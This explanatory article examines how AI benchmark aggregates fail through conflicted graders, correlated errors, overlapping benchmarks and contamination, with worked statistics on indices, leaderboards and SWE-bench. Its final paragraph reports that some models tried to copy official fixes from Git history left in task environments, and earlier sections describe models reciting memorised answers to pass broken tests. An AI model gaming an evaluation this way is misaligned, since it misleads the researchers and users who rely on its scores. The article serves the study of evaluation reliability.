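# Source reliability and correlated failure in AI evaluation aggregates

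## What evaluation aggregates are and how their sources fail

An evaluation aggregate is a single score, ranking or forecast that combines several sources. The best-known aggregates in artificial intelligence are the leaderboards and indices people use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. A source is anything that contributes to the aggregate, such as a test, the organisation that runs it, a judge who marks the answers, a forecaster or a company that supplies data. Each source is noisy, and averaging cancels part of the noise, but how much depends on where the errors come from.

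Most sources of AI scores are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the humanities and dozens of other subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* introduced it because models had passed 90% on an older test, Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them.

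Running a benchmark requires a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools a model uses to work through the tasks. The choice of harness can change the score. For example, the data company Surge AI publishes GDP.pdf, a benchmark of a hundred tasks about long professional documents. Surge AI gives the model the raw PDF through the model provider's document reader and uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark the answers. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs the same tasks but extracts the text first, adds page images if the model accepts them, and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to mark the answers. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

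A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. A capability index combines models' scores on several benchmarks to put the models on one scale. In a meta-evaluation, researchers evaluate the tests themselves, for example by checking a benchmark's answer key or comparing an automatic marker with human markers. A pooled forecast combines several people's probabilities for an event into one number, such as the mean or median, much as an index combines benchmark scores.

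### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis publishes the method for its Intelligence Index, a capability index that takes a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each get a quarter of the weight. The current version, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026 and differs from October's version 5.0 only in how one physics benchmark is graded.

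| Component | Weight | Task | Maker | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Long business projects | Artificial Analysis | Panels of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Office workflows across simulated apps | Zapier | Program |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions on long documents | Surge AI | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real software projects | Cognition | Tests and GPT-6 Luna |
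| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Work at a command line | Stanford researchers, Laude Institute, volunteers | Tests |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific workflows at a command line | Stanford researchers and the Terminal-Bench team | Tests |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics | The CritPt team | The CritPt team's server |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual recall, with penalties for wrong guesses | Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.6 Luna |
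| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Refined questions from Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | GPT-5.6 Luna |

Eight of the nine components yield percentages. The ninth, AA-Briefcase, yields an Elo rating, a number fitted to many head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase at launch with a rating of 1,812, which converts to 0.656 and adds 9.8 points to its index score.

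Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at launch with 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Opus scored 46% on FrontierCode, 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 61% on the physics subset and 68% on HLE-Diamond. After weighting, these scores contribute 6.9, 8.9, 6.1 and 6.8 points, together about half of the total.

Artificial Analysis runs all nine benchmarks itself. Its founders, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, said in an interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that they do this because laboratories prompt their models differently. When models are only a few points apart, the prompts can determine which one scores higher. Hill-Smith cited Google, which gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples in every topic to get a figure above GPT-4's on MMLU. A score that a developer measures and publishes itself is called a self-reported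 score. Other aggregators rely partly on outside results. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, publishes its own runs alongside results from official leaderboards and primary sources.

The choice of components also affects the result. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that models had saturated, and put more weight on held-out questions to prevent gaming. With version 5, the weight of benchmarks with private questions or held-out answers rose to 60%. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters the developer has released or plans to release) was 3 points under version 4.3 and 12 under version 5. These figures are on different scales, so the increase does not mean that open models fell far behind within weeks.

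### Compromised, conflicted and correlated sources

A source is compromised when leakage, error, fraud or a breach means its output no longer measures what people think it measures. Leakage is often contamination, where a model's training data contains test questions or answers, either exact or reworded. The usual check for contamination is a holdout, a set of questions that the benchmark's operator keeps from developers.

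Humanity's Last Exam has plain errors in its answer key. The research organisation FutureHouse audited its 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using some independent experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to how the makers selected questions, which was to test candidates on the leading models of the time and favour those the models got wrong. A question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes checking each question.

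*HLE-Verified* gives an idea of how much faulty items lower scores. Seven models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average after researchers revised the exam, and 30 to 40 points on items where the question or answer had been faulty. The exam made up 10% of the Intelligence Index until October 2026, so if those gains carry over to the questions in the index, the faults lowered a typical model's index score by 0.7 to 1 point. An error that lowers every model's score about equally hardly changes the ranking, but it makes all the models look weaker than they are.

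A source is conflicted if its owner, funder or operator gains from a particular result. Until version 5, the index included a benchmark built on GDPval, a set of office tasks that OpenAI wrote and its own models competed on. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate index for cyber defence that draws partly on benchmarks from its partners, including IBM and Nvidia, which both develop their own models.

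The operator, Artificial Analysis, has interests too. Its founders told Latent Space that nobody pays to appear on its public leaderboard, but the company sells private benchmarking to firms that build AI. It lists Andrew Ng and Shawn Wang, known as swyx, among its backers. Swyx conducted the Latent Space interview, which introduces the company as the "independent gold standard" of AI benchmarking. An article from Ng's education company, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, discloses his investment.

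None of this is evidence of a false score. Artificial Analysis also guards against cheating by the developers it ranks. It registers accounts under other domains and reruns its tests through them, so that a laboratory cannot quietly serve testers a better model than it sells. Hill-Smith said that no laboratory had objected, because each wants to believe that its rivals cannot cheat either. Outsiders have a harder time checking Artificial Analysis itself, because the private questions that protect its index from contamination also prevent anyone else from repeating the test.

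Correlated sources are sources whose errors tend to go the same way because they share a cause. For example, the two articles on Humanity's Last Exam give similar figures for the share of wrong or misleading answers, about 29% in The Decoder and about 30% in Ríos, but neither corroborates the other because both report the FutureHouse audit. In the Intelligence Index, the shared cause may be a harness. Artificial Analysis's own harness, Stirrup, runs components worth 40% of the weight, and the open-source mini-swe-agent runs the two Terminal-Bench components, worth 25%. A model that performs poorly with one harness loses points on several components at once. The company's other indices aren't independent checks either. Its Finance & Accounting Index, for example, takes 30% of its weight from AA-Briefcase and 25% from AA-Omniscience.

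A single source can be conflicted, correlated and compromised. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, marks HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience and GDP.pdf, which together carry 30% of the index. It is conflicted because OpenAI gains when its models rank higher. Its verdicts on the three components are correlated because any quirk in its marking affects all three. It would also be compromised if it accepted loose answers when they were written in the style of OpenAI's models. If that added 4 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on each component, Astra's index score would rise by 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 points, enough to overturn Opus's lead at launch.

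Nobody has shown that Luna favours models in this way. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older graders, from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, with Luna, citing its strong agreement with human judgement. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest rise, 2.7 points, went to Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. This is evidence against gross favouritism, but the same update also changed another benchmark, so the grader's own effect is uncertain. Whether one better grader is preferable to three from different makers can be worked out arithmetically.

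### What averaging cancels

Let each of n sources report the true value plus an error. Suppose that the errors are zero on average, that each has variance s², and that any two have correlation r. The variance of the mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so

Var(mean) = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

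With r = 0 this is the familiar s²/n. The effective number of sources is the number m of independent sources that would give the same precision as the correlated ones in hand. Setting s²/m equal to the expression above gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten sources whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10/5.5, or 1.8, independent sources, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. As n grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 here. If each source's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in the mean of ten independent sources has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. At r = 0.5, that standard deviation is 3.7 points for ten sources and approaches 3.5 as more are added.

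For positive r, one can split each source's error into a part common to all sources, with variance rs², and a part specific to that source, with variance (1 − r)s². The ceiling exists because averaging reduces the source-specific parts but does not change the common part.

Unequal weights reduce the effective number of components slightly further. The variance of a weighted mean is s²((1 − r)Q + r), where Q is the sum of the squared weights. For the nine weights in the table, Q is 0.125, so if their errors are independent and equal in size, the nine components are equivalent to eight equally weighted independent ones. At r = 0.2 they are equivalent to 3.3, and at r = 0.5 to 1.8, the same as with equal weights. Nobody has published the true r for this index, and it surely varies from pair to pair. The two Terminal-Bench components use the same harness and have some of the same makers, so they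 presumably share more error with each other than either does with AA-Omniscience.

The same formula applies to a change of grader. Suppose three components are equally weighted and a new grader makes the same error on all of them. If the old graders' errors were independent, the new grader's error must have a standard deviation at least 42% lower than theirs for the average to become more precise. If the old errors had a correlation of 0.5, 18% is enough. A single grader can therefore be better than several, but the less correlated their errors were, the more precise it has to be.

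### Random error and shared bias

The errors described so far average out to zero, but an error can also include bias, which repeating the measurement does not remove. In January 2026 Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company repeats its tests often enough to know the index to within about one point either way, at 95% confidence. That interval covers variation between runs, but not leaked questions, a lenient grader, or a wrong answer key, which produces the same wrong mark every time. It also leaves out the chance involved in choosing questions. Five attempts at each of the 40 problems in the physics subset give a precise estimate of how a model does on those 40. But a model that scores 61% could easily score 7 or 8 points higher or lower on a different 40 of the same kind, which would move the index by most of a point.

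If k of n equally weighted sources are too high by b points, the mean rises by kb/n points. For example, if three of ten benchmarks are inflated by 8 points each, the mean rises by 2.4 points. Adding uninflated sources reduces this bias, but if the same fraction of the new sources is inflated, the bias stays the same while the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

Sources can share an error without disagreeing any more than usual. If all n sources are too high by b, the mean is also too high by b, but the spread between them is unchanged. If only some are too high, the spread can even shrink. The four scores of Claude Opus 5.5 quoted above, 46, 59, 61 and 68, have an equally weighted mean of 58.5 and a standard deviation of 8.0. If leaked questions had raised the lowest score from 46 to 58, the mean would rise by 12/4 = 3 points, as the formula predicts, while the standard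 deviation would fall to 3.9, so anyone judging the two sets by consistency would prefer the corrupted one.

The leave-one-origin-out test is a more direct check. The analyst removes every source that shares one origin, such as everything that GPT-5.6 Luna grades, and recomputes the aggregate. This requires provenance, a record of the questions, data, harness, operator, funder and date behind each score.

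### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Benchmark scores correlate across models when they measure real ability as well as when they share errors, so it would be a mistake to use their correlation as r in the formula. Suppose models differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 10 points, and every benchmark adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, even though they share no error. With r = 0.8, the formula gives ten benchmarks an effective number of 1.2, when the correct number is ten.

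If the errors correlate at 0.5, the correlation between scores becomes (100 + 12.5)/125 = 0.9. The effective number of sources drops from ten to 1.8, but an observer sees only the rise in correlation from 0.8 to 0.9, which a wider range of ability among the models would also produce.

Scores on sound benchmarks should rise together when a model does more work, as the effort settings of current models show. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. No component carries more than 15% of the weight, so the 23-point rise must have come from at least two components, and probably from most. Contamination across several benchmarks would also raise their scores together. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing the scores with evidence that does not share the suspected cause, such as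 a holdout, a corrected answer key, a second harness or human markers. Separately, the number of distinct abilities that a suite of benchmarks measures, its effective dimensionality, can be well below the number of tests when the benchmarks overlap.

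## The Open LLM Leaderboard and overlapping benchmarks

The Open LLM Leaderboard is a well-documented case of overlapping tests. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran it from 2023 to March 2025 and ranked open-weights models by their average score on six benchmarks. The scores are still public, so researchers can work out how much the benchmarks overlapped and how that affected the ranking.

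### What the leaderboard averaged

Hugging Face's researchers built the leaderboard because they could not reproduce the scores in other developers' papers and announcements. Developers published those scores without usable code and often obtained them with prompts that showed a model at its best. The researchers ran every model themselves on the same questions, using the same evaluation harness from the research group EleutherAI. In the ten months to June 2024, the leaderboard drew more than two million visitors.

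That month Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks. The maintainers explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that models had reached human-level scores on several of the old tests, and that some models showed signs of training on test data. Some tests also had faults. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the evaluation harness treated a colon as the end of the answer, which penalised models that wrote at length. Several models from the Chinese company 01.AI had scored zero on GSM8K but later did well on harder mathematics.

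| Benchmark in version 2 | Task | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions, a harder revision of MMLU | Ten choices |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Four choices |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Logic, language, arithmetic and general knowledge | Two to 19 choices |
| MuSR | Long puzzles, such as murder mysteries | Two to five choices |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems from school competitions | Exact answer |
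| IFEval | Explicit instructions, such as including a keyword | Rules a program can check |

Before averaging, Hugging Face rescaled each score so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect score earned 100. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gets 0 on an open-answer test and 52 on a test with two choices per question, while model B gets 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 for A and 25 for B, which puts A ahead. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4 because it is barely better than guessing, and B's 40 becomes 0 because it is worse than guessing. The new averages are 2 for A and 5 for B. Rescaling also changes the weights, because one raw point becomes two points on a two-choice test but only 1.1 on a ten-choice test.

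The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, when its second version held results for 4,576 models. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the maintainers closed it because its six benchmarks did not assess the reasoning and agentic abilities that newer models were gaining. The next day, burtenshaw posted a list of community-run leaderboards on Hugging Face's site, recommending them as more sustainable than relying on one company. A commenter objected that those leaderboards covered only the big providers' models, which left independent developers with nowhere to compare their own.

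### Effective dimensionality

The overlap between the six benchmarks was not a reason for the closure. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured it a year later using effective dimensionality, a statistic that summarises in how many independent ways the models' scores differ.

The calculation starts from a matrix with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. Subtracting each row's mean leaves only the differences between models. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. The next component is the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variance, and so on until six components account for all of it. The variances of the components form the spectrum of the matrix. They are proportional to the squares of its singular values, σᵢ, so component i has a share pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² of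 the total variance. The effective dimensionality is

ED = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ = 1 / Σpᵢ².

If one component has all the variance, ED is 1. If six components have a sixth each, it is 6.

On the leaderboard, the first component had 75.6% of the variance. If the other five had shared the remaining 24.4% equally, each would have had 4.88%, and

ED = 1 / (0.756² + 5 × 0.0488²) = 1 / (0.5715 + 0.0119) = 1.71.

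The actual figure is 1.66, a little lower because the five shares were unequal. Even if the second component had accounted for all the remaining variance, ED would have been 1.58, so the first component's share almost determines ED.

For n benchmarks with equal variances, where every pair of scores has correlation r, the definition reduces to

ED = n / (1 + (n − 1)r²).

This resembles the formula for the effective number of sources, but here r is the correlation between scores, not errors, and it is squared. Six benchmarks have an ED of 1.66 when every pair correlates at 0.72.

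The real correlations varied between benchmarks. BBH and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96, which stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven model subgroups Sha and Zhao tried. Hugging Face had noticed at launch that the two were "rather well correlated". IFEval overlapped least with the rest. Removing IFEval changed ED by 0.30, while removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02. Sha and Zhao call IFEval irreplaceable, but part of its independence may come from its format. Hugging Face warned that IFEval favours models tuned for chat, and the leaderboard included models with and without that tuning.

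*BenchScope* contains some careless errors. Its reference list gives three works placeholder identifiers ending in five zeros, and its figure for the first component of one software benchmark is 34% in a table but 51% in the text. The leaderboard results are safer to rely on because anyone can recompute them from the public scores.

Other collections of benchmarks overlap as much or more. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the first component explained 95% across 23 cybersecurity tasks, an ED of about 1.1, though with only ten models.

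### Double counting and the ranking

The leaderboard's average weighted its six benchmarks equally. BBH and MMLU-Pro together made up a third of the average, although they ranked models almost identically. A model that scored 6 points higher on both gained 2 points on the average, while a model that scored 6 points higher only on IFEval gained 1.

Removing MMLU-Pro barely changes the overall order. Sha and Zhao compared the rankings with and without it using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They got 0.946, which means about 97% of pairs of models stay in the same order. Nine of the top ten models stay there, but the leader drops to fourth and a variant of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B takes first place. Further down, 1,477 models move by more than a hundred places, a distance of about 2% of the table's length.

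Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. When every combination of weights was equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. These weights were often lopsided, with the largest averaging 41%. But even when Sha and Zhao kept each weight typically within five percentage points of one sixth, the leader changed in 12% of the draws. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

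Overlap only partly explains this fragility, though Sha and Zhao attribute it to overlap. Removing a duplicate benchmark changes the effective weights. But if all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no change of weights could alter the leader, so overlap by itself makes a ranking more stable. The lead is fragile because the best models are close together and have different strengths. Sha and Zhao's figures support this reading. When they sorted the models by average score and computed ED for 500 at a time, it was 1.40 in the upper middle of the table and 2.52 at the top. The choice of weights therefore matters more at the top, where readers are most likely to look.

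Agreement with the full ranking is a poor guide to which benchmarks to keep. The four-benchmark set that best reproduces the six-benchmark ranking is IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro (τ = 0.943). It matches best because it includes both near-duplicates and so, like the full ranking, counts their shared signal twice.

### Benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

A composite loses almost nothing by combining two near-duplicates, but it can represent two negatively correlated benchmarks only poorly. Let s₁ and s₂ be scores on two benchmarks, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r. Let c be any composite, scaled in the same way. The average of c's correlations with s₁ and s₂ is half the covariance of c with s₁ + s₂. That covariance cannot exceed the standard deviation of s₁ + s₂, which is √(2 + 2r). The average is therefore at most

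√(2 + 2r) / 2 = √((1 + r)/2),

and the lower of the two correlations cannot exceed the average. An equally weighted sum of s₁ and s₂ reaches this ceiling. Sha and Zhao prove the result for composites of the two benchmarks alone, but the argument given here also covers composites that include other benchmarks.

A composite score can correlate with both of two benchmarks at up to 0.99 if the benchmarks correlate at r = 0.96, but only up to 0.71 if they are uncorrelated. Sha and Zhao give the example of MATH and MuSR, which had a correlation of −0.64 among 188 models. No composite could correlate above 0.42 with both, so someone choosing among those models would do better to look at the two scores separately.

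The example holds only for the 188 models with public scores on each subtask, a sample that overrepresents well-known models. Across all 4,576 models, MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.5, which raises the ceiling to 0.87, and all fifteen pairs of benchmarks correlate positively.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mostly to model size. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, so a population with a wide range of sizes shows a positive correlation. But after they controlled for size, the correlation was still +0.32 in the full population and −0.63 in the subset, so size cannot explain most of the gap. Selection might explain it. If models become well known by doing well overall, those that are weak on both tests drop out, and the remaining models with low MuSR scores tend to have high MATH scores. Sha and Zhao mention selection as a possible cause but do not test it.

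### Limits of the measure

Effective dimensionality (ED) depends on the models tested as well as the benchmarks. Across the seven subgroups, the leaderboard's ED ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. How the strength of the models affects overlap is hard to predict. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, found much more overlap among the 50 weakest models than among the 50 strongest. On the leaderboard, by contrast, the weakest models had the highest ED of all, 2.65, probably because they were mostly guessing on GPQA and MuSR, and luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another.

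Sha and Zhao present ED as an upper bound on the number of independent abilities, because pass/fail data inflate it. In simulations with a known number of abilities, ED was 1.5 to 8 times too high. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has an ED of 29, but only eight of its components stood out from shuffled data, and at most two reappeared reliably when the researchers split the models into halves. The leaderboard's 1.66 is not inflated in this way because it comes from average scores. The bound can also fail, since a component with little variance can still reflect a real ability. For a benchmark of function calling, where models operate other software, ED was 1.5, but comparing the spectrum with random data revealed three components.

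ED also cannot distinguish a shared ability from a shared flaw. In the earlier example of ten benchmarks of one ability, the effective number of sources falls from ten to 1.8 when the benchmarks' errors correlate at 0.5, but ED falls only from 1.5 to 1.2. ED can therefore be low whether the benchmarks are equivalent to ten independent measurements of the ability or to fewer than two.

Researchers have traced some of the shared variance to particular causes. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analysed the leaderboard's first version and found a general factor behind all its benchmarks. It also found an additional correlation between MMLU and GSM8K, which it attributes to MMLU's science and mathematics questions. This overlap in content is harmless unless someone mistakes the two benchmarks for separate evidence.

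Across 4,395 models, scores on 19 BBH subtasks had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part that model size predicted. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability is best explained as a proxy for size. That conclusion is stronger than the results justify, since most of the correlation remained after the adjustment and size explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Size is also a cause of real ability, so not everything it explains should be treated as error.

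A scoring flaw that benchmarks share is harder to see in their correlations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval generally give no credit for answering "I don't know", and neither does BBH. On BBH, the harness takes the lettered choice that the model rates most probable, so the model cannot decline to answer. The average of these tests is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge. Adding another benchmark with the same scoring rule would not fix this, even if its correlation with the others were low.

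Sha and Zhao advise maintainers to flag any two benchmarks that correlate above 0.9 and consider one of the two dispensable. Retiring one saves computing time and ends the double counting, but it also removes a way to detect contamination. If MMLU-Pro's questions leaked into a model's training data and BBH's did not, the model's MMLU-Pro score would be unusually high relative to its BBH score. Keeping both benchmarks but giving the pair the weight of one ends the double counting and preserves that comparison.

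## SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond: test questions in the training data

Two cases from 2026 provide direct evidence of contamination, whereas an unusually high score on one of two similar benchmarks is only indirect evidence. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, after it found that leading models could recite the answers to some of its tasks. The developers of Soofi S, a German language model, disclosed that they had trained it on reworded questions from GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the science test GPQA.

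### Tasks from public software projects

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses the history of software projects to create test questions. On the code-hosting site GitHub, users describe a bug or missing feature in an issue, and a developer responds with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change, or patch, without access to the tests used to grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the rest already pass and should continue to do so. The human developer's fix is called the gold patch.

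Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI worked with software engineers to screen them. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

The benchmark was used for safety assessment as well as marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks without help as a key part of the "medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework. A risk assessment that relies on the benchmark could understate a model's capability if the tests reject correct work, or overstate it if the answers have leaked.

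### The audit of 138 tasks

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

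They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details of the human fix that the issue did not mention. For example, one issue asks a program to show Python type hints in its diagrams, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct patch fails if it gives the function another name. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the issue did not request. For example, one pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, but the task described only one. The last seven had miscellaneous faults.

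The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Applying the 59.4% rate to those would be wrong, since OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to solve, and unfair tests make tasks harder. Overly strict tests are probably rare among the tasks that o3 solved reliably, but overly lenient tests could be common there, and an audit of failures would not find them.

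*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, offers evidence that the automatic grader is too lenient. METR showed software maintainers the original human fixes alongside five models' patches that had passed the grader, and the maintainers would have rejected many of the models' patches. METR assumed that they would also have rejected every patch that failed the grader, and called this fairly reasonable. But two weeks earlier OpenAI had published evidence that the grader wrongly fails some patches, so the true share of acceptable patches may be higher than METR's method implies.

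If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest attainable score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% would then be 97% of the maximum, and any model scoring above 83.6% would have to pass some tests it had no fair way to pass. Models were already passing such tests, as GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

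### Answers from memory

One of the 31 tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 and predicts that hidden tests will check for the new behaviour.

The model need not have seen the benchmark, since a programmer who had read Django's release notes could have made the same guess. A model that has memorised how the project developed will pass an unfairly narrow test that an equally good programmer without that knowledge will fail. The wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam lowered most models' scores by similar amounts, but a narrow test favours whichever model has memorised the most.

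OpenAI then looked for memorised tasks more systematically. It used GPT-5 to question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, the tests and the gold patch, and 15 turns to try different prompts. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the model being questioned had revealed. In cases of strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its prompts.

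For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the correct change, including line numbers. Claude quoted a code comment word for word. Given a hint about a missing username, GPT-5.2 correctly stated that the fix also covered a missing password, which was not in the hint.

OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered or how often the probe gives a wrong result. The examples therefore show that contamination reached models from all three companies, but not how many points it added to any score or which company gained most. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because, according to METR, Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. However, OpenAI had helped create the benchmark it was criticising, and its own model was among those with memorised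 answers.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI built from a wider range of projects. According to *What Is SWE-bench Pro*, a guide by the software vendor Verdent, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, of which 731 are public, 858 are held out and 276 are private. The public tasks cover four programming languages. When OpenAI ran its memory probe on Pro, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

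Models also appeared to have plenty of room to improve on Pro. The best models at its launch, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, solved only 23.3% and 23.1% of the public tasks, according to Scale Labs, while most leading models scored over 70% on Verified. The Center for AI Safety added Pro to its public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described the benchmark as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. Within eight months of the first results, the best score on Pro had reached 80.3%.

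Objections began the day after OpenAI's recommendation, with a post on the forum LessWrong called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. A commenter said they had audited the whole set and found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names from the original fix, as in Verified. The commenter had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, checked SWE-bench Pro's grader by running ten agent configurations three times each on 30 tasks and having a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the grader was wrong in about a third of the trials. Datacurve's more detailed figures are that it rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones. If those descriptions are right, the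 overall error rate must be between 8.5% and 24%, and the "third" looks like the sum of the two. One bad test can also cause wrong grades for every attempt at its task, so 900 attempts at 30 tasks give much less information than 900 independent trials.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* ended the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the endorsement. OpenAI had used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

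The similarity of the two figures is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both reviews started from the same 286 tasks and the engineers could see the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither review could have found any broken tasks that the filter missed among the other 445. This makes OpenAI's estimate of about 30% more likely to be too low than too high, provided that the reviewers did not mistake hard tasks for broken ones.

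The scores also provide a clue that the best model may have memorised solutions. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but by the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some had tests that were too lenient, but the agents' review named this as the main fault in only 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark). The model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks with a different main fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description. The engineers' counts give a minimum of about 36. A model could pass such tasks by memorising the original developer's solution or by guessing what the developer did, so this doesn't prove memorisation.

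The task environments also contained the projects' Git history, a log of past changes, and in some cases an agent could find the official fix there. A model could exploit this leak even if its training data were clean. According to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in 25% of the trials examined, Opus 4.7 in 18%, Gemini models in about 1% and GPT models in none. These figures include unsuccessful attempts, and the talk did not give exact sample sizes. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

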